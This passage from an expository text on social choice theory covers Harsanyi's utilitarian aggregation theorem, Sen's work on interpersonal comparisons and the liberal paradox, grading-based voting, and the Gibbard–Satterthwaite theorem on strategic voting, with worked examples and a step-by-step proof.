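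She then prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. For example, if B is worth 0.9, she likes it as much as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. In an even chance of B or C, we can replace B with that lottery. The result is a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of C, so the utility is 0.45, the average of 0.9 and 0.

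Her preferences determine this utility function except for its zero and its unit. If u represents them, so does αu + β for any positive α and any β, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. We can therefore use lotteries to compare the strength of one person's preference for A over B with that of her preference for B over C, but not with the strength of someone else's preference.

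Here are two possible sets of utilities for the five voters:

| Three voters' values for A, B, C | Two voters' values for B, C, A | Total for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

As with the earlier ratings out of 10, B has the highest total in one case and A in the other, although the rankings are the same. The Borda count in effect sets every middle value at 0.5. Adding the values also makes sense only if the distance from 0 to 1 means the same for every voter, which we can't learn from their choices between lotteries.

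### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from Bergson's welfare function, which can take any form that suits its author's ethics. He showed that a few conditions about risk leave only one form. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then group utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

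$$W(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \cdots + w_nu_n(x) + c.$$

The conditions so far allow negative weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give the further condition that makes positive weights possible: the group must also prefer one lottery to another if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. Set the group's utility at 0 when both get coconuts, and toss a coin:

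| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Lottery 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither of them cares which lottery they face, so the group must be indifferent too, and the two lotteries have the same expected group utility:

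$$\tfrac12 W(\text{apple, strawberry}) = \tfrac12 W(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

Group utility is therefore the sum of a part for Ann's apple and a part for Bob's strawberry. To find Ann's part, recall that she is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, the group must share her indifference, so W(apple, coconut) equals a times W(banana, coconut). That last number is Ann's weight. The same argument for Bob gives

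$$W(\text{apple, strawberry}) = w_{Ann}\,a + w_{Bob}\,s.$$

This proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi needed a similar assumption, which he made explicit only in 1992. Peitler and Schlag prove the theorem without it in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024). Suppose that for each person, options d and e have the same total utility as options f and g. Then everyone is indifferent between an even chance of d or e and an even chance of f or g. The group must be indifferent too, so its utility for g follows from its utilities for the other three. After we remove every option like g, the remaining individual utilities vary enough for some weighted sum to match any group utility.

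The result also holds approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a decision-maker comes close to respecting unanimity, her utility function is close to a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's result doesn't hold when people disagree about probabilities. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that if people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group generally can't both respect unanimity and maximise expected utility. Unanimity is also less persuasive when beliefs differ. If Ann is 90% sure of rain and Bob is 90% sure of sunshine, both may want to bet all their fruit on the weather, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that the group should respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under that rule, the group's utility is again a weighted sum of individual utilities.

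### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's conditions allow any positive weights. In the second case above, A wins with equal weights, but B wins if each B-voter counts double. The theorem also concerns a single profile of preferences, so the weights could change whenever anybody's preferences do. "Equal weights" also means little so far, because doubling the unit of one person's utility and halving her weight leaves the group's preferences the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that no version of the theorem can guarantee equal weights unless the utility scales have a meaning.

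Harsanyi thought impartiality supplied what was missing. In 1953 he had imagined an observer who judges a society as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Her expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities. But to calculate it, she must compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry, and Robbins had denied that science could make such comparisons.

The philosopher John Broome reversed the order of the argument. As Nebel explains in an online comment, Broome held that when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are already comparing their well-being. The weights in Harsanyi's formula would then express our comparisons. This explains what the weights mean, but it gives people who disagree about them no way to resolve the disagreement.

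### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark doubted that Harsanyi's formula had much to do with utilitarianism, even with equal weights. Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility was the square root of her welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of welfare each with one in which they have 10 and 0. Total welfare is 10 in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the square roots add up to 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's group prefers the equal outcome. Philosophers call this view *prioritarianism*, because it gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. The theorem is consistent with prioritarianism, so it can't establish utilitarianism by itself.

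In 1986 Sen complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" to add up. Weymark argued in 1991 that even the addition depends on how we choose to represent preferences. If we replace each person's expected utility U with the number $e^U$, her preferences stay the same, but the group now maximises a product of these numbers instead of a sum.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves quotes Harsanyi's reply that if we choose every policy by adding these utilities, refusing to call them welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". As Greaves admits, this misses Sen's point, because Sen wanted a reason to identify these utilities with welfare in the first place.

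She defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She suggests that before decision theory, utilitarians had not settled what it means for one gain in welfare to be twice another. Similarly, saying that one box is twice the size of another is unclear until we specify height or volume. Broome had proposed defining this through risk, so that one gain is twice another if a 50% chance of the first is as good for the person as getting the second for certain. This has the odd consequence, which Broome acknowledged, that a coin toss between doubling someone's welfare and reducing it to zero must be exactly as good for her as keeping what she has. We can accept this as part of the definition if we have no other way to measure amounts of welfare, but anyone who thinks we do will side with Sen.

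Fleurbaey and Mongin found a better answer by doing what Sen had asked for. They start with a utilitarian who has her own measure of each person's welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by the sum. They assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that some weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities ranks outcomes the same way as her sum of welfare. If people's circumstances vary enough, this is possible only if each person's utility is a rescaled version of that person's welfare. Square roots are ruled out because they rank the outcome with 5 and 5 above the one with 10 and 0, while the utilitarian ranks them equal. Everyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must therefore also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

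Someone convinced that people are right to be cautious with their own welfare can use the same proof to conclude that utilitarians must reject one of Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin recognise that the conditions are open to objection.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to one of Harsanyi's axioms, the substitution axiom. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single banana, and the group is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob. By the axiom, the group must also be indifferent between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it. But the coin toss seems fairer, since it gives Bob a chance. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals but rejected it for groups, which may reasonably care about how chances are shared.

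Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted whether a lottery makes a decision fairer. If it does, he added, the lottery of birth has already given everyone an equal chance of being in each position. This second argument is hard to accept, because an official who gave every banana to his friends could use it to defend himself.

Broome gave a stronger reply in 1991. He argued that unfair treatment is itself bad for Bob, so going without a banana after a fair toss is a different outcome from going without because somebody gave it to Ann without a toss. The group can then prefer the toss without violating the axiom. People could excuse any violation by describing the outcomes more finely, so Broome allowed such distinctions only where it is rational to care about them. His reply also makes the theorem harder to prove. The axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes, including one in which Bob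 is certain to lose a fair toss, and it isn't clear how a toss he is certain to lose could be fair.

A similar objection applies to the unanimity condition. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject it when outcomes are risky. They may prefer lottery 1 of the fruit proof, where Ann and Bob either both do well or both get coconuts, to lottery 2, where one of them always does worse than the other. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the lotteries, and the proof that utilities add up depends on treating the two as equally good.

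### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't answer Arrow's question, because it concerns one profile and leaves the weights open. Utilities that we can't compare between people also aren't enough on their own to escape Arrow's theorem. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) found a rule that covers every profile. It sets each person's utility at 0 for her worst option and 1 for her best, then adds the results, as in the totals for the five voters above. They showed that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms.

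Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives another derivation. She extends the Pareto condition to groups: if we divide society in two and both parts favour one lottery over another, society must too. If preferences are varied enough, each person's weight then depends only on their own preferences. Anonymity and a weakened independence condition determine the weight, which is 1 divided by the difference between that person's highest and lowest utilities. Dhillon points out that the rule makes interpersonal comparisons without needing them as input.

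The rule violates Arrow's independence condition. In the first set of utilities, B beats A by 4.7 to 3. Suppose we add a fourth option, D, which all five voters rate at 0. The two B-voters then learn that D is far worse than they thought, and become indifferent between A and a lottery with a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of D. On their new scales D is 0, A is 0.9, C is 0.95 and B is 1. A's total rises to 4.8 while B's stays at 4.7, so A wins, even though nobody has changed her mind about A, B or C, and everyone prefers both A and B to D. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed in 1951 that options nobody wants can affect this kind of scaling.

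Peitler and Schlag show that the rule has to give up only a little of independence. It can still ignore opinions about an unavailable option if each person likes that option exactly as much as some lottery over the others. D fails this test because, after the news, the two B-voters like it less than any other option.

They also describe a version that keeps independence and gives up fixity, Gibbard's requirement that one social preference relation should govern every choice. This version scales each person's utility using only the available options, much like a Borda count recalculated for each set of options. An example they take from Pearce shows the danger. A kindergarten must choose between x and y. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the scale covers only these two options, x wins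 by 4 to 1, because the rule treats one extra toy as equal to a life. If the scale also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing and y wins by nearly 5 to 4. The children's preferences between x and y are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on which other outcomes the scale includes.

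## Sen's case for using more information, from 1970

Relative utilitarianism builds comparisons between people into its scaling rule. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen instead treated such comparisons as a separate assumption. We can then ask which aggregation rules each kind of comparison makes possible.

### What the numbers mean

The input in Sen's framework is a profile of utility functions $(U_1, \ldots, U_n)$, where $U_i(x)$ is a number representing person $i$'s welfare under option $x$. A *social welfare functional* assigns a social ordering to every such profile.

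Some of what the numbers show may be an accident of the scale, as when we change from centimetres to inches. Each assumption about measurement therefore comes with a list of permitted changes. If a permitted change turns one profile into another, the two contain the same information and must get the same social ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the main cases, in which a and every $a_i$ are positive:

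| What we can measure | Permitted change | What we can compare between people | A rule this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility only (Arrow's case) | $\phi_i(U_i)$, with a different increasing function for each person | Nothing | Dictatorship |
| Cardinal utility only | $a_iU_i + b_i$ | Nothing | Dictatorship |
| Ordinal utility, comparable levels | $\phi(U_i)$, with the same increasing function for everyone | Who is better off | Favour the worst off |
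| Cardinal utility, comparable units | $aU_i + b_i$ | Gains and losses | Add up utilities |
| Cardinal utility, full comparability | $aU_i + b$ | Levels, gains and losses | Either of the last two |
| Ratio scale, full comparability | $aU_i$ | All of these, and distance from zero | Add up square roots of utilities |

Arrow's other conditions carry over, but independence now requires the group to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if everyone's *utilities* for x and y are the same in both. This is weaker than Arrow's version because the group's ranking of x and y may change when those utilities change, even if nobody's ranking does.

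### Cardinal utilities alone don't help

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities if we can't compare them between people. The two sets of utilities for the five voters show why. The three A-voters value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0 in the first set, and at 1, 0.1 and 0 in the second. The other two value A at 0 and B at 1 in both sets.

Multiplying each of the three voters' numbers in the first set by 9 and subtracting 8 gives 1, 0.1 and −8. This change is permitted, so the social ordering must stay the same. All five voters now have the same numbers for A and B as in the second set, so by independence the group must rank A and B the same way in both sets. It can't choose B when the three voters like B almost as much as A, and choose A when they like B much less.

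The same method works for any pair of options. If two profiles agree on how each person ranks x and y, we can rescale each person's utilities in the first profile to match her utilities for x and y in the second. The group's ranking of x and y therefore depends only on how each person ranks them. This is Arrow's original independence condition, so his theorem applies.

The size of the gap between a person's utilities for two options is meaningful only when compared with another gap. Independence rules out comparing it with her other gaps, and the ban on interpersonal comparison rules out comparing it with anyone else's. Relative utilitarianism avoids this problem only by violating independence.

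### What comparisons make possible

Suppose Ann and Bob have utilities of 9 and 0 under x, and 4 each under y. Adding up utilities favours x, and looking only at the worst-off person favours y. The two rules need different information, as we can see by changing the numbers:

| Change | Ann and Bob under x | Ann and Bob under y | Totals for x and y | Lowest utility in x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
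| None | 9, 0 | 4, 4 | 9, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Take the square root of every number | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Add 5 to Bob's numbers | 9, 5 | 4, 9 | 14, 13 | 5, 4 |

If only levels are comparable, we may take the square root of every number. This reverses the ranking by totals, so we can't use the sum, but the worst-off person is still better off under y. If only units are comparable, we may add 5 to Bob's numbers. Then x still has the higher total, but this reverses the ranking by the worst off.

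*Maximin* ranks options by the welfare of whoever is worst off. It meets all of Arrow's conditions in their new form, though it declares a tie if the worst-off person does equally well under both options, even when everyone else prefers the same one. *Leximin* breaks such ties by looking at the second worst off, then the third, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed leximin, but applied it to resources such as income and rights instead of welfare. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that when only welfare levels are comparable, a rule that meets these conditions and treats people alike must follow the welfare of whoever is in some fixed position, such as worst off, second worst off or best off.

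With comparable units, the possibilities narrow to one. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that only the sum of utilities satisfies these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers every profile of utility functions.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always complete and transitive.
- *Independence*: the ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
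- *Strong Pareto*: if everyone is at least as well off under x as under y, the group ranks x at least as high. If somebody is also better off, it ranks x above y.
- *Anonymity*: if people exchange utility functions, the social ordering stays the same.
- *Comparable units*: the social ordering stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or add a constant to any one person's.

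The first four conditions imply that only the utilities can matter, and from there the proof for two people is short. Suppose Ann and Bob have 9 and 0 under x, and 5 and 4 under y, so the totals are equal. If we subtract 5 from both of Ann's numbers, they have 4 and 0 under x, and 0 and 4 under y. These are mirror images, so x and y tie by anonymity. We can do this for any two options with equal totals, by subtracting Ann's utility under y from her numbers and Bob's utility under x from his. If x has the higher total, imagine a third option that is worse than x by the same amount for both people and has the same total as y. This option ties with y, and x is better than it by Pareto, so x is better than y.

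Harsanyi needed assumptions about risk to reach a weighted sum. This theorem uses no lotteries, and anonymity makes the weights equal. But it assumes the comparisons between people that Harsanyi's conditions left open. It also excludes leximin from the start, because it allows us to compare only units.

Robert Deschamps and Gevers removed that bias in 1978 by assuming full comparability. They kept the first five conditions and added two more. *Minimal equity* requires that a person who will be better off anyway doesn't always get her way. *Separability* requires that if some people are indifferent among all the options, their welfare levels don't affect the ordering. With at least three people, the rule must then be either leximin or the sum of utilities, though a rule based on the sum may also break ties between equal totals. Anyone who accepts all seven conditions still has to choose between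 these two, which often disagree.

The theorem leaves out prioritarian rules, such as adding up the square roots of utilities. In the example where x gives utilities of 9 and 0 and y gives 4 and 4, that rule favours y. If we add 100 to all four numbers, which full comparability permits, the square roots add up to 20.44 for x and 20.40 for y. This reverses the ranking, so a prioritarian has to know where zero is on the utility scale.

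### Welfarism

The proof assumed welfarism, meaning that only utilities could affect the result. The egalitarian in the Peter-and-Paul example had reason to reject this. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) show in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that welfarism follows from unrestricted domain, independence and *Pareto indifference*, the condition that two options tie if each person is equally well off under both.

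Suppose that people's utilities for x and y in one profile match their utilities for two other options, z and w, in another. Unrestricted domain allows a third profile in which x and z both have x's original utilities, and y and w both have y's. In that profile x ties with z, and y ties with w, so the group must rank x against y as it ranks z against w. By independence, the group must also rank x against y in the first profile as it ranks z against w in the second. Facts about the options other than people's utilities, such as who is rich, therefore can't affect the ranking.

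Comparing the two men's utilities solves part of the problem with Peter and Paul. The poorer man probably starts with the lower utility. A rule that favours the worst off can therefore approve a transfer from rich Peter to poor Paul and reject one from poor Peter to rich Paul, even though each man's ranking is the same in both cases.

But suppose that Peter has grown used to poverty and is content, while Paul is rich and hard to please:

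| | Peter's utility | Paul's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Peter, poor Paul | 8 | 2 |
| After Peter gives to Paul | 7 | 4 |
| Poor but content Peter, rich but dissatisfied Paul | 8 | 2 |
| After Peter gives to Paul | 7 | 4 |

A welfarist must treat the two transfers alike. Leximin and the sum of utilities both approve of taking from the poor man.

Sen thought this happened in real life, because people adjust their desires to what they can expect to get. In data from Bengal in 1944, after the famine, widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", while widowers often did. He also noted that the Indian states with the worst schools and health care typically had the lowest rates of self-reported illness, and that Kerala, which had some of the best, had the highest. Differences in actual health could explain part of such a pattern, but probably not all of it.

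Blackorby and colleagues defend welfarism with a broader idea of welfare that includes health, liberty and accomplishment as well as enjoyment. On that view, poor Peter's utility isn't really 8. This answers the example well, but whoever assigns the numbers must then decide how much each part of a life is worth, and Peter's own report is no longer enough to determine his utility.

### The liberal paradox

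Sen's other argument against relying only on preferences concerns personal freedom. In 1970 he imagined two people, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either one of them reads it or nobody does:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

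If each man should decide whether he reads the book, society must prefer Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, and nobody reading it to Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition society must too, which makes society's preferences cyclic.

Sen proved that no rule with an unrestricted domain can satisfy Pareto, avoid cycles and let at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options. His proof doesn't use independence, and acyclicity is the weakest substitute for a social ordering discussed so far. Interpersonal comparisons don't help either, because Lewd's claim to choose his own books doesn't depend on whether Prude's disgust is stronger than Lewd's curiosity.

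One response is to restrict the domain to tolerant preferences. Julian Blau and others pointed out that the paradox arises only when people have "meddlesome" preferences about other people's private lives. But rights matter most when people are not tolerant.

A second response is that Sen misdescribed rights. Robert Sugden and, separately, Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued that a right gives a person control over an action, whatever the social ranking. This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by a right. In his Nobel lecture, Sen accepted that control matters but denied that this removes the conflict. If each man controls his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't.

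Prude and Lewd could sign a contract that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Both would gain, and each would be using his freedom to give up part of it. But somebody would have to check that Prude was reading, which is an odd way to protect private life.

Sen suggested letting each principle limit the other, depending on what the people involved think about the conflict. Prude may hate Lewd reading the book and still believe that his own disgust should not count. His ranking of the three outcomes can't show this belief.

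### Where comparisons could come from

Robbins had objected to comparing states of mind. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's reply that we could hardly understand other people's feelings at all without comparing them to our own. The comparisons also don't have to be exact. Sen's example is Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans, even if we can't put numbers on either.

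Sen called this *partial comparability*. Suppose we know only that a unit of Ann's welfare is worth between half and twice a unit of Bob's. If Ann gains 5 units from a policy and Bob loses 2, her gain is worth at least 2.5 of his units, so the policy increases total welfare whatever the exact rate. If Bob loses 4, whether total welfare increases depends on the rate, and we have to leave the policy and the status quo unranked.

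We could also compare people by how far they get what they want, as relative utilitarianism does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this treats someone satisfied with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only with caviar, which may be unfair to the person with modest tastes when resources are short.

Comparing resources avoids this problem, and money is the most familiar common unit. But two people with the same income can live very differently if one of them needs kidney dialysis. Sen therefore proposed comparing *capabilities*, meaning what people are able to do and be. The United Nations' Human Development Reports, which compare countries by observed living conditions, take a similar approach. People can still disagree about which capabilities matter most. Roberts pointed out in 1995 that if comparisons are matters of opinion, combining those opinions is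 itself a social choice problem.

Marc Fleurbaey (2007) tried to do without utilities. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. If neither would rather have the other's basket, the division is *envy-free*, and we can tell this from their rankings alone. But whether a division is envy-free depends on how they rank the division in which they swap baskets, so a rule that favours envy-free divisions must violate independence. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition that lets the ranking of x and y also depend on which options each person likes exactly as much as x or y.

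### Engagement or resignation

Sen's work changed how he read Arrow's theorem, which he said in his Nobel lecture "invites engagement, rather than resignation". He thought that economists had given up on welfare economics because they used too little information and demanded too much precision from comparisons between people. Once we allow more information, we may have too many acceptable rules. To measure poverty, for example, we can count the people below a poverty line, and we can also consider how far below it they are and how much inequality there is among them. Several measures do this, and we need further axioms to choose between them. Sen (2014) still held that Arrow's theorem had strengthened our ability to reason about collective decisions.

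This argument is convincing for an official or economist who wants to judge how well a society is doing. Sen pointed out that votes are poor evidence for such judgments, since they leave out people who don't vote. The argument helps less with elections, where officials know only what voters write on their ballots.

### Grades

Ballots can carry more than rankings, though. Suppose five voters grade three candidates as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible:

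| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| 2 | Good | Poor | Terrible |
| 3 | Acceptable | Poor | Terrible |
| 4 | Terrible | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 5 | Terrible | Excellent | Acceptable |
| Median | Acceptable | Good | Poor |

*Median grading* ranks the candidates by their middle grade, so B wins. The voters rank the candidates as in the familiar five-voter profile, where A is the Condorcet winner. If voters 2 and 3 had given the same grades as voter 1, their rankings would be unchanged, but A's median grade would be "excellent" and A would win.

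The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, with an odd number of voters, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. It always produces an ordering, and the ranking of A and B depends only on their grades. Voter 1 is not a dictator, because if she grades A above B and everyone else swaps those two grades, B has the higher median.

Starting in 2007, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into a voting method called *majority judgment*. Many candidates may share a median grade, so the method breaks ties by removing one median grade from each tied candidate and comparing the medians of the remaining grades. Arrow came to take grading seriously. In a 2012 interview, he described voters sorting candidates into classes such as "good" and "very good", said that his theorem did not include this possibility, and added, "This changes the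 nature of voting."

The method depends on voters meaning the same thing by the same grade. Balinski and Laraki require a "common language" of grades, but Michael Morreau, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that they never say exactly what this is. Suppose voters 2 and 3 are harsher graders, so that what voter 1 calls "excellent", voter 2 calls "good" and voter 3 calls "acceptable". Translating their grades into voter 1's terms could show that all three have the same opinions, in which case A should win.

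Morreau proved in 2016 that if voters' standards may differ widely enough, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies again. In Sen's terms, each voter then has her own increasing function, as in the first row of the table of measurements. Median grading escapes Arrow's theorem only if one voter's "good" is comparable with another's, so it needs the same kind of comparison as maximin. Whether voters share a standard is partly an empirical question, and clear descriptions of each grade might bring their standards closer together.

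Voters may also misreport their grades. If voter 1 calls B terrible instead of good, B's median drops to poor and A, her favourite, wins. She would have no reason to do this if she only wanted each candidate's final grade to be as close as possible to her own. Balinski and Laraki proved that, among grading rules that meet their basic conditions, the rules that reward honesty from such voters are those that always pick the grade at a fixed position, such as the middle or the second highest. But they acknowledged that none of these rules guarantees honesty from voters who care about who wins.

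## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on strategic voting, from 1973

Voters who submit rankings can gain by misreporting, just as voters who submit grades can. In the five-voter profile, B wins the Borda count by 7 points to A's 6. Suppose one of the three A-voters moves B to the bottom of her ballot:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 (misreporting) | A | C | B |
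| 2 | B | C | A |

B drops to 6 points and ties with A. If the committee breaks ties alphabetically, A wins, so the voter gets her favourite by pretending to prefer C to B. Social choice theorists call this strategic voting, or *manipulation*. Conitzer and Walsh note in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that "manipulation" is a technical term and need not imply anything underhand.

In 1961, the philosopher Michael Dummett and his co-author Robin Farquharson remarked in passing that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which voting insincerely can never benefit a voter, but they gave no proof (quoted in Salles, *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*). Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the conjecture for all nontrivial rules that don't involve chance, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

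### The theorem

Let f be a voting rule that picks one winner for every profile P of rankings without ties. Write $(P'_i, P_{-i})$ for the profile in which person i reports $P'_i$ and everybody else reports the same as in P. Person i can manipulate the rule at P if, for some false ranking $P'_i$,

$$f(P'_i, P_{-i}) \succ_i f(P),$$

where $\succ_i$ is her true preference. The rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can manipulate it at any profile.

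The theorem is that every strategy-proof rule with at least three possible winners has a dictator, a fixed person whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. An option is a possible winner if it wins in at least one profile.

Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two possible winners, because a voter can never gain by voting for the one she likes less. A dictatorship is also strategy-proof, because the dictator gets her favourite by voting honestly and nobody else's ballot affects the result.

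### The proof

The proof uses a property called *monotonicity*. Under a monotonic rule, if x wins and voters then change their ballots without anyone moving x below an option they had ranked it above, x still wins. This is stronger than Arrow's positive association, because voters may also reorder the other options. The Borda count violates it. A wins with the misreported ballot A, C, B, but changing that ballot to A, B, C makes B win, even though A hasn't fallen on any ballot.

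*Step one: a strategy-proof rule is monotonic.* Suppose people change their ballots one at a time, and person i's change makes y win instead of x. If her old ballot ranks y above x, someone whose true ranking is the old ballot would gain by reporting the new one. If her old ballot ranks x above y, so does her new one, because x hasn't fallen. Someone whose true ranking is the new ballot would then gain by reporting the old one. Either way, the rule isn't strategy-proof.

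Muller and Satterthwaite (1977) showed in *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness* that the two conditions are equivalent when voters may submit any ranking. Economists often call strong positive association "Maskin monotonicity", as Klaus and Bochet do in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*.

We can ignore options that never win, because the argument in step one also shows that moving them around on a ballot can't change the winner.

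*Step two: if everyone prefers x to y, y doesn't win.* Suppose y did win. If everyone moves x to first place and y to second, only x is above y, and it was above y before, so by monotonicity y still wins. But x is a possible winner, so it wins in some other profile. If everyone in that profile switches to the same new ballots, x is first on all of them, so by monotonicity x still wins, which is a contradiction because the same ballots can't elect both x and y.

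Step three is to show that one profile can be enough to prove that a group has power over a pair. A group G *blocks* y with x if y never wins when everyone in G prefers x to y. If x wins in even one profile where everyone in G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, then G blocks y with x.

To see why, suppose y wins in a second profile in which everyone in G prefers x to y. In a third profile, let everyone in G rank x first and y second, and everyone else rank y first and x second. If people change their ballots from the first profile to the third, x doesn't fall below anything it was above, so x wins. If they change from the second profile to the third, the same is true of y, so y wins, which is a contradiction.

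*Step four: power over one pair spreads to every pair.* Suppose G blocks y with x. Take a third option z and put any other options below these three:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of G | x | y | z |
| Everyone else | y | z | x |

G blocks y. By step two, z can't win because everyone prefers y to z, and no other option can win because everyone prefers x to it. So x wins, although only the members of G prefer x to z. By step three, G blocks z with x. If the members of G rank z, x, y instead, z wins by the same reasoning, so G also blocks y with z. As in Arrow's proof, repeating these two replacements gives G the same power over every pair.

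*Step five: a powerful group contains a smaller powerful group.* By step two, the group of all voters has this power over every pair. Take any group with this power over every pair and split it in two. Let the first part rank x, y, z, the second part y, z, x, and everyone else z, x, y, which is Condorcet's cycle again. The whole group prefers y to z, so z can't win. If x wins, only the first part prefers x to z, so that part blocks z with x. If y wins, only the second part prefers y to x, so that part blocks x with y. By step four, one of the parts has power over every pair. We can keep splitting until one person is left. No option can win if she prefers another possible winner, so her favourite among the possible winners always wins.

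### The parallel with Arrow

Monotonicity takes the place of independence, because step three uses it to extend a conclusion about x and y from one profile to others. Requiring a single winner takes the place of requiring a social ordering, because the rule must then choose something even when preferences form a cycle. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) similarly follows Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem but works directly from strategy-proofness.

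The original proofs used Arrow's theorem. From a strategy-proof voting rule, we can construct a social ranking that places x above y if x would win when every voter moved x and y to the top of their ballot, keeping the two in the same order. This ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so it must have a dictator, who is also a dictator under the voting rule.

The economist William Vickrey had noticed the connection in 1960. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* quotes his remark that rules satisfying independence and a form of positive association are "immune to strategy".

 

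The same paper (2011) traces the later proof to this idea. Vickrey was right, but by Arrow's theorem the only such rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships. This also weakens McLean's defence of independence, that rules which violate it invite strategic voting. Every non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners invites strategic voting in some profile.

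### Grades, approvals and other ballots

Voters can still manipulate an election when ballots use grades, as median grading showed, and Gibbard proved that no other kind of ballot prevents manipulation either. His main theorem concerns *game forms*, procedures in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine an outcome. An action might be a ranking, a set of scores or a plan for a whole series of votes.

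An action is *dominant* for a person if, whatever anyone else does, it serves her at least as well as any other action would. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, gives the formal version. If g is the game form and s is any list of everybody's actions, then t is dominant for person k when

$$g(t, s_{-k}) \succsim_k g(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

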